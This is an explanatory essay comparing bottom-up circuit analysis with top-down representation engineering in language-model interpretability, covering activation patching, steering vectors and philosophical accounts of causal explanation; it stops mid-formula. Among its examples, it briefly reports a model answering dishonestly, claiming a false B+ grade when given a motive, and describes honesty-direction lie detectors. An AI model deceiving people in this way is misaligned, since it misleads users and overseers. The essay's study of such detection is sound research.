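# Linking top-down and bottom-up interpretability: can high-level causal descriptions be mapped onto a model's mechanisms?

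## Circuits, representations and how researchers intervene on them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network as it turns inputs into outputs. Bottom-up work starts with the network's parts and tries to trace how they produce a behaviour. Top-down work starts with a concept, such as honesty, and looks for the pattern of internal activity that goes with it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call bottom-up work mechanistic and top-down work concept-based.

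In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) changed how honestly a chat model answered by editing its activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer. They first recorded the activations while instructing the model to be honest on some runs and dishonest on others, and extracted a single vector from the differences. Adding this vector to the activations made the model answer honestly even when the prompt told it to lie. After they subtracted it, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain said that the highest mountain was in the United States. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding a vector of this kind raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 35.9 to 42.4 percent.

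The experiment shows at least that activity along one particular direction in activation space affects whether the model's answer is true. It doesn't show which parts of the network normally produce that activity, which later parts use it, or how. Top-down and bottom-up researchers disagree about whether the result still counts as causal understanding and whether anyone can fill in the missing details.

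### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. With a normalisation step left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

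h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part of that layer has added its share. The layers only ever add, so the stream at any point equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that earlier components have written. This is why it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed. It is also why steering is so easy to do: the researcher's vector is just one more term in the sum.

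The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. The query-key part determines which positions the head reads from. It computes a query at the current token and a key at every token the head can attend to, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position. The output-value part transforms the content at those positions with a fixed pair of matrices, and the head adds the weighted result to the stream at the current token.

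The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the neurons' activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. Each neuron corresponds to one column of the second matrix, so it can only add more or less of one fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

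Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a network harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) motivated its work on alternatives to neurons with the standard example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation of such polysemantic neurons has been superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. As Bereska and Gavves explain, a network can use these to store far more features than it has neurons. The features interfere with each other slightly, but this does little harm as long as few of them are active at once. On this account, the natural unit is a direction, which may involve many neurons, and researchers can measure a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction.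 They find such directions, without naming the concepts in advance, by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Researchers challenged that account in late 2026. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mess in Inception v1, and that most of it came from ordinary flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons write as well as what makes them fire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron can also fire on unrelated texts and still have a simple output. One of their examples adds the token "John" both when the text concerns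 a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that they can also be described concisely.

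In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, so the largest model was sparser only in relative terms. Researchers do not seem to have settled on the right unit of analysis. Finding one good direction for a concept also doesn't rule out others. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several places where the network represents refusal.

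### Removing and replacing activations

Much of the work on circuits uses one small task, indirect object identification, as its testbed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the task its name and studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The model has to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. To measure smaller changes, Wang and colleagues used the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, called the logit difference, which averaged 3.56.

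Ablation is the simplest way to test whether a component matters here. Researchers run the model on the sentence, overwrite the output of, say, one attention head, let the later layers compute as usual, and check how far the logit difference falls. Overwriting the output with zeros can disrupt computations unrelated to the task, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's mean output over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This mean keeps information about the sentence's grammar and the presence of names, but not about which name occurred twice.

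Activation patching replaces the average with a value from one particular other run:

1. Run the model on a second input, for instance the same sentence with other names, and store the activation of interest.
2. Run it on the original input, but put in the stored activation at the chosen place.
3. Let the rest of the network compute from there and compare the output with that of the untouched run.

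Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the input, m is the measure of the output (here the logit difference), z is the patched activation, z₁ is its natural value and z₂ the value that the researcher forces on it. Ablation fits the same formula, with zero or a mean as z₂. An interchange intervention is also a patch of this kind, made to test whether the activation plays the part of a named variable in a proposed algorithm.

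An ordinary patch measures the total effect of a change, through all routes. To find which heads act directly on which others, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which passes the replaced value along chosen connections only. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out a three-step algorithm: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where they change the queries of the name mover heads so that these attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it. The output-value part of these heads does copy names, ranking a name it was given among its top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared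 with less than 20 percent for an average head.

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in the same study, other heads took over a job they do not normally do. A small drop in performance after an ablation can therefore mean either that the component does nothing or that other components compensate for it. The circuit also includes only attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer except the first barely reduced performance, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what those layers contribute.

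### Adding a vector

Steering needs no list of components. At a chosen layer, and at one or more tokens, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αv

and lets the model continue. The vector v gives the direction of the push, and the number α its strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

The most common way to compute v is to take the difference in means. Researchers collect two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, such as instructions to be honest and instructions to be dishonest, and record the activation at the same layer and token position for every prompt. They then average the activations within each set and subtract the second average from the first. This cancels out, at least roughly, whatever the two sets have in common, but any other difference between them stays in the vector, so the choice of prompts matters a good deal. Zou and colleagues mostly used a related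 method, principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.

They also compared several recipes on the concept of utility, meaning how good or bad a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, was the best at telling good situations from bad ones, yet adding it to the activations changed the model's output little or not at all. The difference in means did best overall across three tests: classifying, steering, and removing the direction to see whether accuracy fell. Removal means subtracting from h the part that lies along v,

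h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

which is ablation applied to a direction instead of a component. The failure of the logistic regression vector is a useful warning. That one can read a concept off the activations does not mean that the same direction drives behaviour.

Function vectors sit between the two approaches, because they are steering vectors put together from known heads. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that show a task by example, such as a list of words each followed by its opposite, and end with a new word to complete. They built the vector for a task like this:

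1. For every attention head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, patch in one head's average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat for each head and average over tasks.
4. Keep the heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

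The researchers kept ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model. They then added the summed vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, counting only questions that the model gets right when it sees ten examples. Averaging the whole residual stream instead brought GPT-J to only 9.5 percent, so selecting specific heads clearly helped.

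Todd and colleagues found the heads that produce the function vector, but not the steps by which later layers use it. The vector stops working when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers later computations and does not itself contain the answer. The set of heads found may also depend on the search method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), which picks heads by how far their output on a task departs from a predicted average, reports one task on which the two methods agreed on only two heads out of ten. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors work mainly when taken from the colon just before the answer, and that they failed to carry tasks over to prompts without examples in Gemma 3 models.

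### Marr's levels

Interpretability researchers often relate circuits to concept directions using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues explains the levels with a cash register, and they apply in the same way to a model's processing of the sentence about Mary and John.

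| Level | Question | Cash register | Indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | It adds | Names the person who receives the drink |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, on what representations? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other |
| Implementational | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or silicon | 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small |

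For deception, He and colleagues treat how a model represents the truth and the intention to deceive as a question at the algorithmic level, and which layers, units and heads carry out the deception as a question at the implementational level. The honesty vector would then be an algorithmic finding and a circuit an implementational one. He and colleagues think most interpretability research so far has dealt with implementation.

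Others assign the levels differently. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that mechanistic interpretability aims at the algorithmic level, since it seeks the steps that lead from input to output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) places the study of both representations and algorithms on that level. Zou and colleagues describe the two lower levels separately for each approach. In the bottom-up approach, the algorithmic level consists of connections between nodes, which neurons and circuits implement. In the top-down approach, it consists of representational spaces, which the activity of populations of neurons implements. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation in any case.

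Whether concept directions and circuits belong to different levels of description is partly a question of terminology. A list of 26 heads describes an implementation, but adding a note of what each head does comes close to stating an algorithm. The answer still affects what it means to link the two. If they belong to different levels, linking them means finding out which parts realise which representation. If they belong to the same level, they are two partial descriptions of one process and should be consistent with each other.

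### Location first or algorithm first

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define a full mechanistic explanation as one that states what algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. They sort methods by whether researchers look for the algorithm or its location first.

In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour of the whole model, and only then work out what its parts compute. They test the circuit by measuring its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full model's. The work on indirect object identification largely followed this order, with researchers tracing back from the output to find the relevant attention heads and then working out what those heads do.

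The "what-then-where" strategy begins with a guess at the algorithm. Researchers write down its variables and steps, then search the activations for places that behave as those variables should. They test the match with interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network, after a patch at the supposed location of a variable, gives the output that the algorithm predicts for the same change. Distributed alignment search can look for a variable among directions that run across many neurons, so the location need not be a set of neurons. Steering for honesty also starts from a "what", but only a single concept, with no claim about the steps that lead to it or from it. Writing down the algorithm's steps is the hard part of what-then-where. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and that researchers have so far proposed a few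 candidates by hand.

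## The case for studying representations without tracing mechanisms

A steering experiment identifies a concept but not the computations that produce or use it. Zou and colleagues defend this approach and want researchers to study representations "on their own terms", without first tracing the underlying circuits. They model this research on cognitive neuroscience.

### Two views of the brain

Neuroscientists explain thought in two different ways. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains it by the connections between particular neurons. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by representational spaces, which arise from the joint activity of large populations of neurons. The specific connections between neurons matter much less on this view.

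Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of dots and has to report which way most of them are moving. A Sherringtonian follows the signal from neurons that respond to motion in one direction to neurons that add up the evidence until there is enough for a decision. A Hopfieldian records many neurons at once and treats their joint activity as a point in a space, with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice. The decision is the path this point takes as the activity changes.

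Zou and colleagues see circuit research as the Sherringtonian view applied to neural networks. They think it has explained simple mechanisms well but complex phenomena badly. The Hopfieldian view had no counterpart in machine learning when they wrote in 2023. They meant representation engineering to provide one, but so far it has done so only in part. The Hopfieldian view also covers how one representation turns into another, and a steering vector corresponds to one of the axes in the monkey example, not to the path. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments dealt mainly with subspaces and left trajectories to later work.

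In their appendix, they argue more generally that representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability, "just as biology is not applied chemistry". One could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a program from its assembly code (the low-level instructions that a processor executes), but doing so wouldn't necessarily be useful.

So far this is hard to dispute. Zou and colleagues go further when they call mechanisms "flawed" for understanding complex systems, arguing that emergent phenomena are by definition not found in the parts. But a circuit consists of parts and their connections, and a property that no single part has may still follow from how the parts fit together. Zou and colleagues still recommend research at both the bottom and top levels, and borrow the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's image of "staircases" between them.

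Zou and colleagues also argue from robustness. Residual networks for image recognition, whose layers add to a running stream as a transformer's do, still work surprisingly well after researchers delete entire layers, and later studies found similar robustness in language models. Zou and colleagues call these findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition". That seems too strong, because deleting one layer leaves in place everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream, and a circuit description can include redundancy. For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, they identified the heads that took over.

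Robustness does count against explaining a behaviour by a fixed list of parts that are all necessary for it. Bereska and Gavves draw roughly this narrower conclusion when they argue that models reorganise after damage, which undermines methods that assume fixed circuits. Robustness is also a problem for explanations based on directions. In their experiments on utility, Zou and colleagues made a vector by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". The vector steered the model well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy.

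### Reading and controlling a representation

Zou and colleagues call their reading method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with a brain scan. They write prompts that make the model engage with the concept or process they want to read. For a concept such as utility, the prompt describes a scenario and asks how much of the concept the scenario contains. For a process such as honesty, which they call a function, they give the model the same task under two opposed instructions. They record activations at the last token of the prompt for a concept, and at every token of the response for a function. They can usually extract a direction in activation space from between 5 and 128 examples, and they read a new activation by taking its dot product with that direction.

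The honesty direction distinguished new examples of honest and dishonest instructions with more than 90 percent accuracy. The researchers also tested a truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was right 29.9 percent of the time when it picked the answer to which it assigned the highest likelihood. When the researchers used the direction to pick the answer instead, they were right up to 69.8 percent of the time. They infer that the model often represents the truth but asserts something else.

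A reading on its own is only a correlation, and Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence:

| Experiment | What the researcher does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from the activity | The activity goes along with the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the activity | The activity affects behaviour |
| Termination | Removes the activity | The model needs it |
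| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then puts the activity back | The activity is enough |

Most of their experiments are of the first two kinds.

For control, a fixed reading vector pushes every input in the same direction. A stronger method computes a new vector for each input. It runs the model on the question twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and adds the difference in activations at each layer. This contrast vector raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points to 54.0 percent, the best result on that test in 2023, but required more than three times the usual computation. A third method trains small changes to the weights so that the model produces the shifted activations itself. It reached 47.5 percent with almost no extra computation.

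The fixed reading vector's 6.5-point gain is better evidence for a stable representation of honesty than the 18.1-point gain on the same model that made the approach well known. Most of the larger gain depended on working out, separately for each question, how a truthful and an untruthful answer would differ.

### From an intervention to a cause

Bereska and Gavves draw a general lesson from experiments like these. Such interventions "don't operate via specific mechanisms", they write, but offer "a promising approach for extracting high-level causal understanding". Read literally, the first half can't be right, because an added vector affects the output only through what later layers do with it. The sensible reading is that the researcher does not have to know what those layers do. The reasoning behind the claim plausibly runs as follows:

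1. Changing a representation changes the model's behaviour in a way that is specific to one concept.
2. If intervening on one variable changes another, the first is a cause of the second.
3. A high-level variable can be the right grain for a causal explanation.
4. So researchers can have causal understanding of a model without knowing the mechanism.

Zou and colleagues' best support for premise 1 is an experiment on memorisation. They extracted a direction that separates famous literary openings from invented ones, and subtracted it while a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model completed well-known quotations. The share of quotations the model reproduced exactly fell from 89.3 to 37.9 percent. Subtracting a vector with the same components in shuffled order only lowered it to 87.4 percent, so the size of the vector cannot explain the effect. The model also didn't simply get worse at remembering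 things, since its accuracy on the years of historical events only fell from 97.2 to 96.2 percent.

Other results are harder to interpret. A vector that the researchers derived from examples of racial bias also reduced biased assumptions about gender and occupation. They take this as a sign that the model has a unified representation of bias, but it could equally mean that the vector captures something less specific than bias.

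Premise 2 comes from interventionism, a theory that ties causes to what one could change by manipulating them. One of its main proponents, Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, gives a minimal condition, which amounts to this:

X causes Y in circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changes X from x₁ to x₂ would change Y from y₁ to y₂.

For steering, X is how far the activation at some layer lies along the honesty direction, Y is whether the model answers honestly, and B is the model and the kind of prompt. The condition does not specify how X affects Y. This is ordinary in science. For example, a clinical trial can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure before anyone knows how.

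However, the intervention has to change X without also changing Y by some other route. In an example that goes back to John Locke, pounding an almond into paste changes its colour, but it changes so much else that it is a poor way to find out what the colour does. A large steering vector might have the same problem. The shuffled vector in the memorisation experiment rules out general disruption, but not the possibility that the real vector carries a second property along with the intended one.

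Philosophers have also objected that such theories are circular, because an intervention is itself a cause and the theory therefore defines causation in terms of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses this objection. It is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce causation to something else, but it hardly matters to a researcher who already knows what was written into the activations and wants to know what effect it had.

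Premise 2 therefore seems safe, but it establishes less than it may appear to, because the causal claim is specific to the circumstances B. Woodward calls a causal relationship stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. A vector can meet the minimal condition on one set of prompts without being stable across others.

### The right grain

Premise 3 concerns the level of description. Woodward discusses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The pigeon is shown a scarlet target and pecks. We can say that the target's scarlet colour caused the pecking, or that its red colour did. Both claims are true by the minimal condition, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped the pigeon from pecking. But the claim about red is more proportional to the effect,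 because the claim about scarlet leaves out that crimson would also have made the pigeon peck.

An explanation can fail to be proportional by asserting a dependence that does not exist (falsity) or by leaving out one that does (omission). The better it avoids both errors, the more proportional it is. In his commentary *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Christopher Hitchcock stresses that comparing explanations in this way involves the claims made with a variable as well as the choice of variable.

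The activation of a large model at one token is a list of several thousand numbers. Suppose the model answers honestly whenever the activation lies far enough along one direction, however it varies in other directions. Then the full list is like "scarlet" and the position along the direction is like "red". Woodward calls this relation conditional irrelevance, meaning that once the high-level variable is fixed, further lower-level differences don't change the effect. He considers it central to whatever autonomy high-level explanations have.

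Woodward also argues that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on what explains it, so the lower level doesn't necessarily contain the better explanation just because everything follows from it. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, yet said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. The answer presumably followed from his theory, but nobody had shown how. Similarly, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model and compute every output from them, but doing so explains nothing about honesty. Woodward's theory of explanation therefore supports the earlier point about neurotransmitters.

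None of this shows that any particular direction has the right grain, and Woodward says that the facts sometimes favour the lower level. To test the honesty direction, a researcher would have to hold the activation's position along it fixed, vary the rest of the activation, and check whether honesty changes. The four kinds of experiment that Zou and colleagues distinguish do not include this one. Their closest evidence is that a direction found on one dataset often works on another.

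In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argued that interventionism could end up favouring explanations so high-level that they are almost empty, an objection that applies especially strongly to steering. One of her counterexamples is a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. A pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the variable matches the effect perfectly and satisfied the definition of proportionality that Woodward used at the time. Woodward accepted the counterexample and reformulated the definition so that the variable now fails because it leaves out every other colour.

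A vector made from two opposed sets of prompts may have the same fault as the scarlet-and-cyan variable. Instructions to be honest and instructions to lie are two cases, chosen by the researcher, from a much larger range that also includes sincere mistakes, flattery, fiction, and true statements meant to mislead. The vector has this fault if it separates only the two chosen cases.

Proportionality may be the wrong test. In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) applied measures from information theory and concluded that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous, and that specificity is much more informative. In one common sense, a cause is specific to the extent that its different values produce different values of the effect, so a dimmer is a more specific cause of a room's brightness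 than a switch is. By that standard, turning honesty on and off would have low specificity. An edit that replaces one particular fact with another looks more promising. Zou and colleagues made a model relocate the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and it then correctly inferred that the tower and the Louvre were in different cities. But this was a single demonstration, and they reported no success rate.

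### What the vector stands for

According to Premise 1, the change in behaviour is specific to a concept, which researchers usually name after the prompts they used. An honesty vector, for example, is the direction that separates instructions to be honest from instructions to lie, but it could in principle encode obedience to an unusual request, or role-playing, instead.

Zou and colleagues have some evidence against this. They tested the honesty direction in scenarios that give the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, a student has received a D-, but the teacher's records have disappeared, so the teacher asks everyone what grade they got. The model first admitted to the D-. When the prompt added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the reading along the honesty direction shifted towards dishonesty.

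They also report cases in which the label fits badly. Their lie detector responded to passages in which the model was only reasoning about the consequences of lying. Their immorality indicator responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, which they think may mean it does not reliably track intent. With few examples, the extracted direction occasionally captured a superficial feature that the examples happened to share.

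Bereska and Gavves describe a similar weakness in a method that searches, without labels, for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Later work found that arbitrary features can meet this condition as well as knowledge does, and that the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In sufficiently capable models, the method might also detect a simulated character's knowledge instead of the model's.

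Manipulation helps with this problem but does not solve it. If adding the vector makes answers more honest, the direction is related to honesty. But the model may not ordinarily use that direction to produce honest answers, in which case steering would create a state that plays no role in the network's normal operation. Experiments can test this possibility directly, and they are more relevant to premise 1 than any philosophical argument.

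### Whether a cause is an explanation

Even someone who grants all three premises can object that they don't fully support a conclusion about "causal understanding". On Woodward's account, there is no large gap between the premises and the conclusion, because he uses "causal claim" and "causal explanation" interchangeably and takes an explanation to be information about what the effect depends on. He considers an explanation deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

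By this measure, a steering vector explains a little. It shows what the model would have done with more or less activity along one direction, but not what in the prompt normally produces that activity or under what conditions the effect would disappear.

A defender of the top-down approach can reply that the remedy is more high-level variables, and not circuits. Zou and colleagues offer a small example. They define the risk of an action as

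Risk(s, a) = E[max(0, −U(s′))]

where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ a situation that may result, and U(s′) its utility. Risk is thus the expected loss, with good outcomes counted as zero. They extracted separate directions for utility, probability and risk, had a larger model generate five plausible consequences for each action, and computed risk from the readings for utility and probability. On a logarithmic scale, the result rose in a straight line with the direct reading for risk, most clearly in the earlier layers.

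This is what a top-down explanation with several connected variables might look like. The correlation alone doesn't show that the model computes risk from the other two quantities, since all three readings could depend on something else in the text. Testing that would require changing the activity associated with utility and checking whether the risk reading changes too, but it wouldn't require tracing a circuit.

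Mechanistic researchers have a different standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms, and argues that the field's explanatory strategies need examination as much as the models do. High-level dependencies may be enough if explaining a network means saying what its answer depends on. But if it means saying how the network produces the answer, no number of them will be enough, because each leaves open how the network gets from one variable to the next. The conclusion in step 4 therefore holds only for understanding what the answer depends on, though understanding how the network produces it is also worth having.

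### The argument against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, the last-named author on the paper by Zou and colleagues, took a harder line two years later. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that researchers should put fewer resources into mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

Part of the case is that scientists study other complex systems without tracing every component. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not add up the contributions of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind cannot capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If the paragraph were complete, it should be possible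 to build a far smaller model that does the same things. They conclude that a short explanation must leave out the many unusual cases for which no simple rule works, and that a system often becomes dangerous in those cases.

They then list interpretability work that gave disappointing results. Images generated to show what a neuron responds to were often too strange to interpret. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a second dataset. A circuit study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months, and the components it found did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced it would give lower priority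 to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

The record justifies caution, but it is less one-sided than the AI Frontiers essay suggests. Saliency maps trace a decision to parts of the input but show little about the steps in between, so Bereska and Gavves classify such methods as attributional, not mechanistic. It is also unclear whether models will become harder or easier to interpret. Bereska and Gavves think the gap between human concepts and a model's may widen as architectures change, but also that more capable models may represent things in ways that people find easier to interpret.

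The compression argument counts against a complete explanation of a whole model, which most circuit studies don't attempt. For example, the circuit for indirect object identification covers one narrow behaviour. Its algorithm can be stated in one sentence, but that doesn't imply that GPT-2 small could be made smaller.

The same argument applies to the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which is to set safety objectives and then assess and engineer a model's compliance at the level of representations. A direction for honesty compresses the model's behaviour far more than a circuit does, and it is just as likely to miss the unusual cases. A concept direction can also lose its apparent meaning on a second dataset, as the BERT neuron did.

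## The case for explaining behaviour through circuits

Researchers who study circuits have two main objections to concept directions. The first is that whoever looks for a direction chooses the concept, and the model may not use it. The second is that someone who doesn't know the steps of the computation can't explain why an intervention works or say when it will fail.

Arithmetic illustrates the problem with chosen concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. The model answered 95 and explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. A top-down researcher would probably start from the same textbook algorithm and look for a variable that holds the carried digit. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation, they found a different procedure. One path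 estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9, and later features combined the two results.

A poem from the same study shows why the steps matter for interventions. The model had to write a second line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Steering with these features at the line break changed the final word, but steering at any other token had no effect. Someone with only a vector for "rabbit" could have found the right token by trying them all, but would not have known why it worked.

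### Parts, activities and organisation

These objections rest on the view, held by philosophers of science such as Carl Craver, that a mechanistic explanation should describe a system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon. A description that leaves out some of the parts or activities is only a sketch of a mechanism. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) also repeats Craver's warning that words like "cause", "encode", "produce" and "represent" often refer to an activity without giving any detail of how it happens.

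By this standard, the honesty experiment of Zou and colleagues gives a sketch, because it claims that a model "represents" honesty and that this representation "causes" honest answers, and both words are on Craver's list. The claim can still be true, and on Woodward's account it is causal knowledge. Craver's followers want more because, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, mechanisms explain by opening the black box between cause and effect. The two accounts are compatible, since researchers also use interventions to find out what each part of a mechanism contributes, but they differ on when an explanation is complete.

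*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability partly by its use of causal-mechanistic explanations, and distinguishes it from concept-based interpretability on that basis. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe an even stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Few researchers have adopted it, and it would exclude most early circuit work. Induction heads, for example, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To satisfy the strict definition, a researcher would also have to explain how the model detects that the text is repeating and how it gets from the attended token to a prediction.

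Most published circuits are therefore sketches too, though with fewer gaps. A sketch can still be a step towards a fuller explanation. Williams and colleagues note that the search for a mechanism typically begins with identifying the phenomenon to explain, and that behavioural data can help suggest sketches of the mechanism behind it.

### Finding and testing a circuit

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) distinguishes dividing a system into physical parts from dividing it by the roles those parts play. Wang and colleagues did both in their study of indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small has to answer "Mary" rather than "John".

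They began by path patching each attention head's direct connection to the output, which picked out three late heads, the name movers. On average, these heads gave 59 percent of their attention to the right name. To find out why they look there, the researchers patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, and found the four S-inhibition heads. They then patched the paths into those. At each stage, they examined where the new heads attend and ran experiments to test what they do. In the end they sorted 26 heads into seven classes:

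| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copy the name they attend to, "Mary", to the output |
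| Negative name mover | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover | Take over the copying when researchers disable the name movers |

This work also corrected the simple description of the algorithm as dropping the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first occurred. The position signal has the larger effect, and it reduces attention to that position regardless of which name is there. A researcher who searched only for a variable holding the repeated name might have missed the position signal.

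Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. For faithfulness, they ablated every head outside the circuit and measured the logit difference. The circuit alone reached 87 percent of the full model's value of 3.56. For minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit made a difference in some setting, and found that each accounted for at least 1 percent of the original value. Completeness requires that the circuit and the model behave alike after losing the same heads. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

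|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

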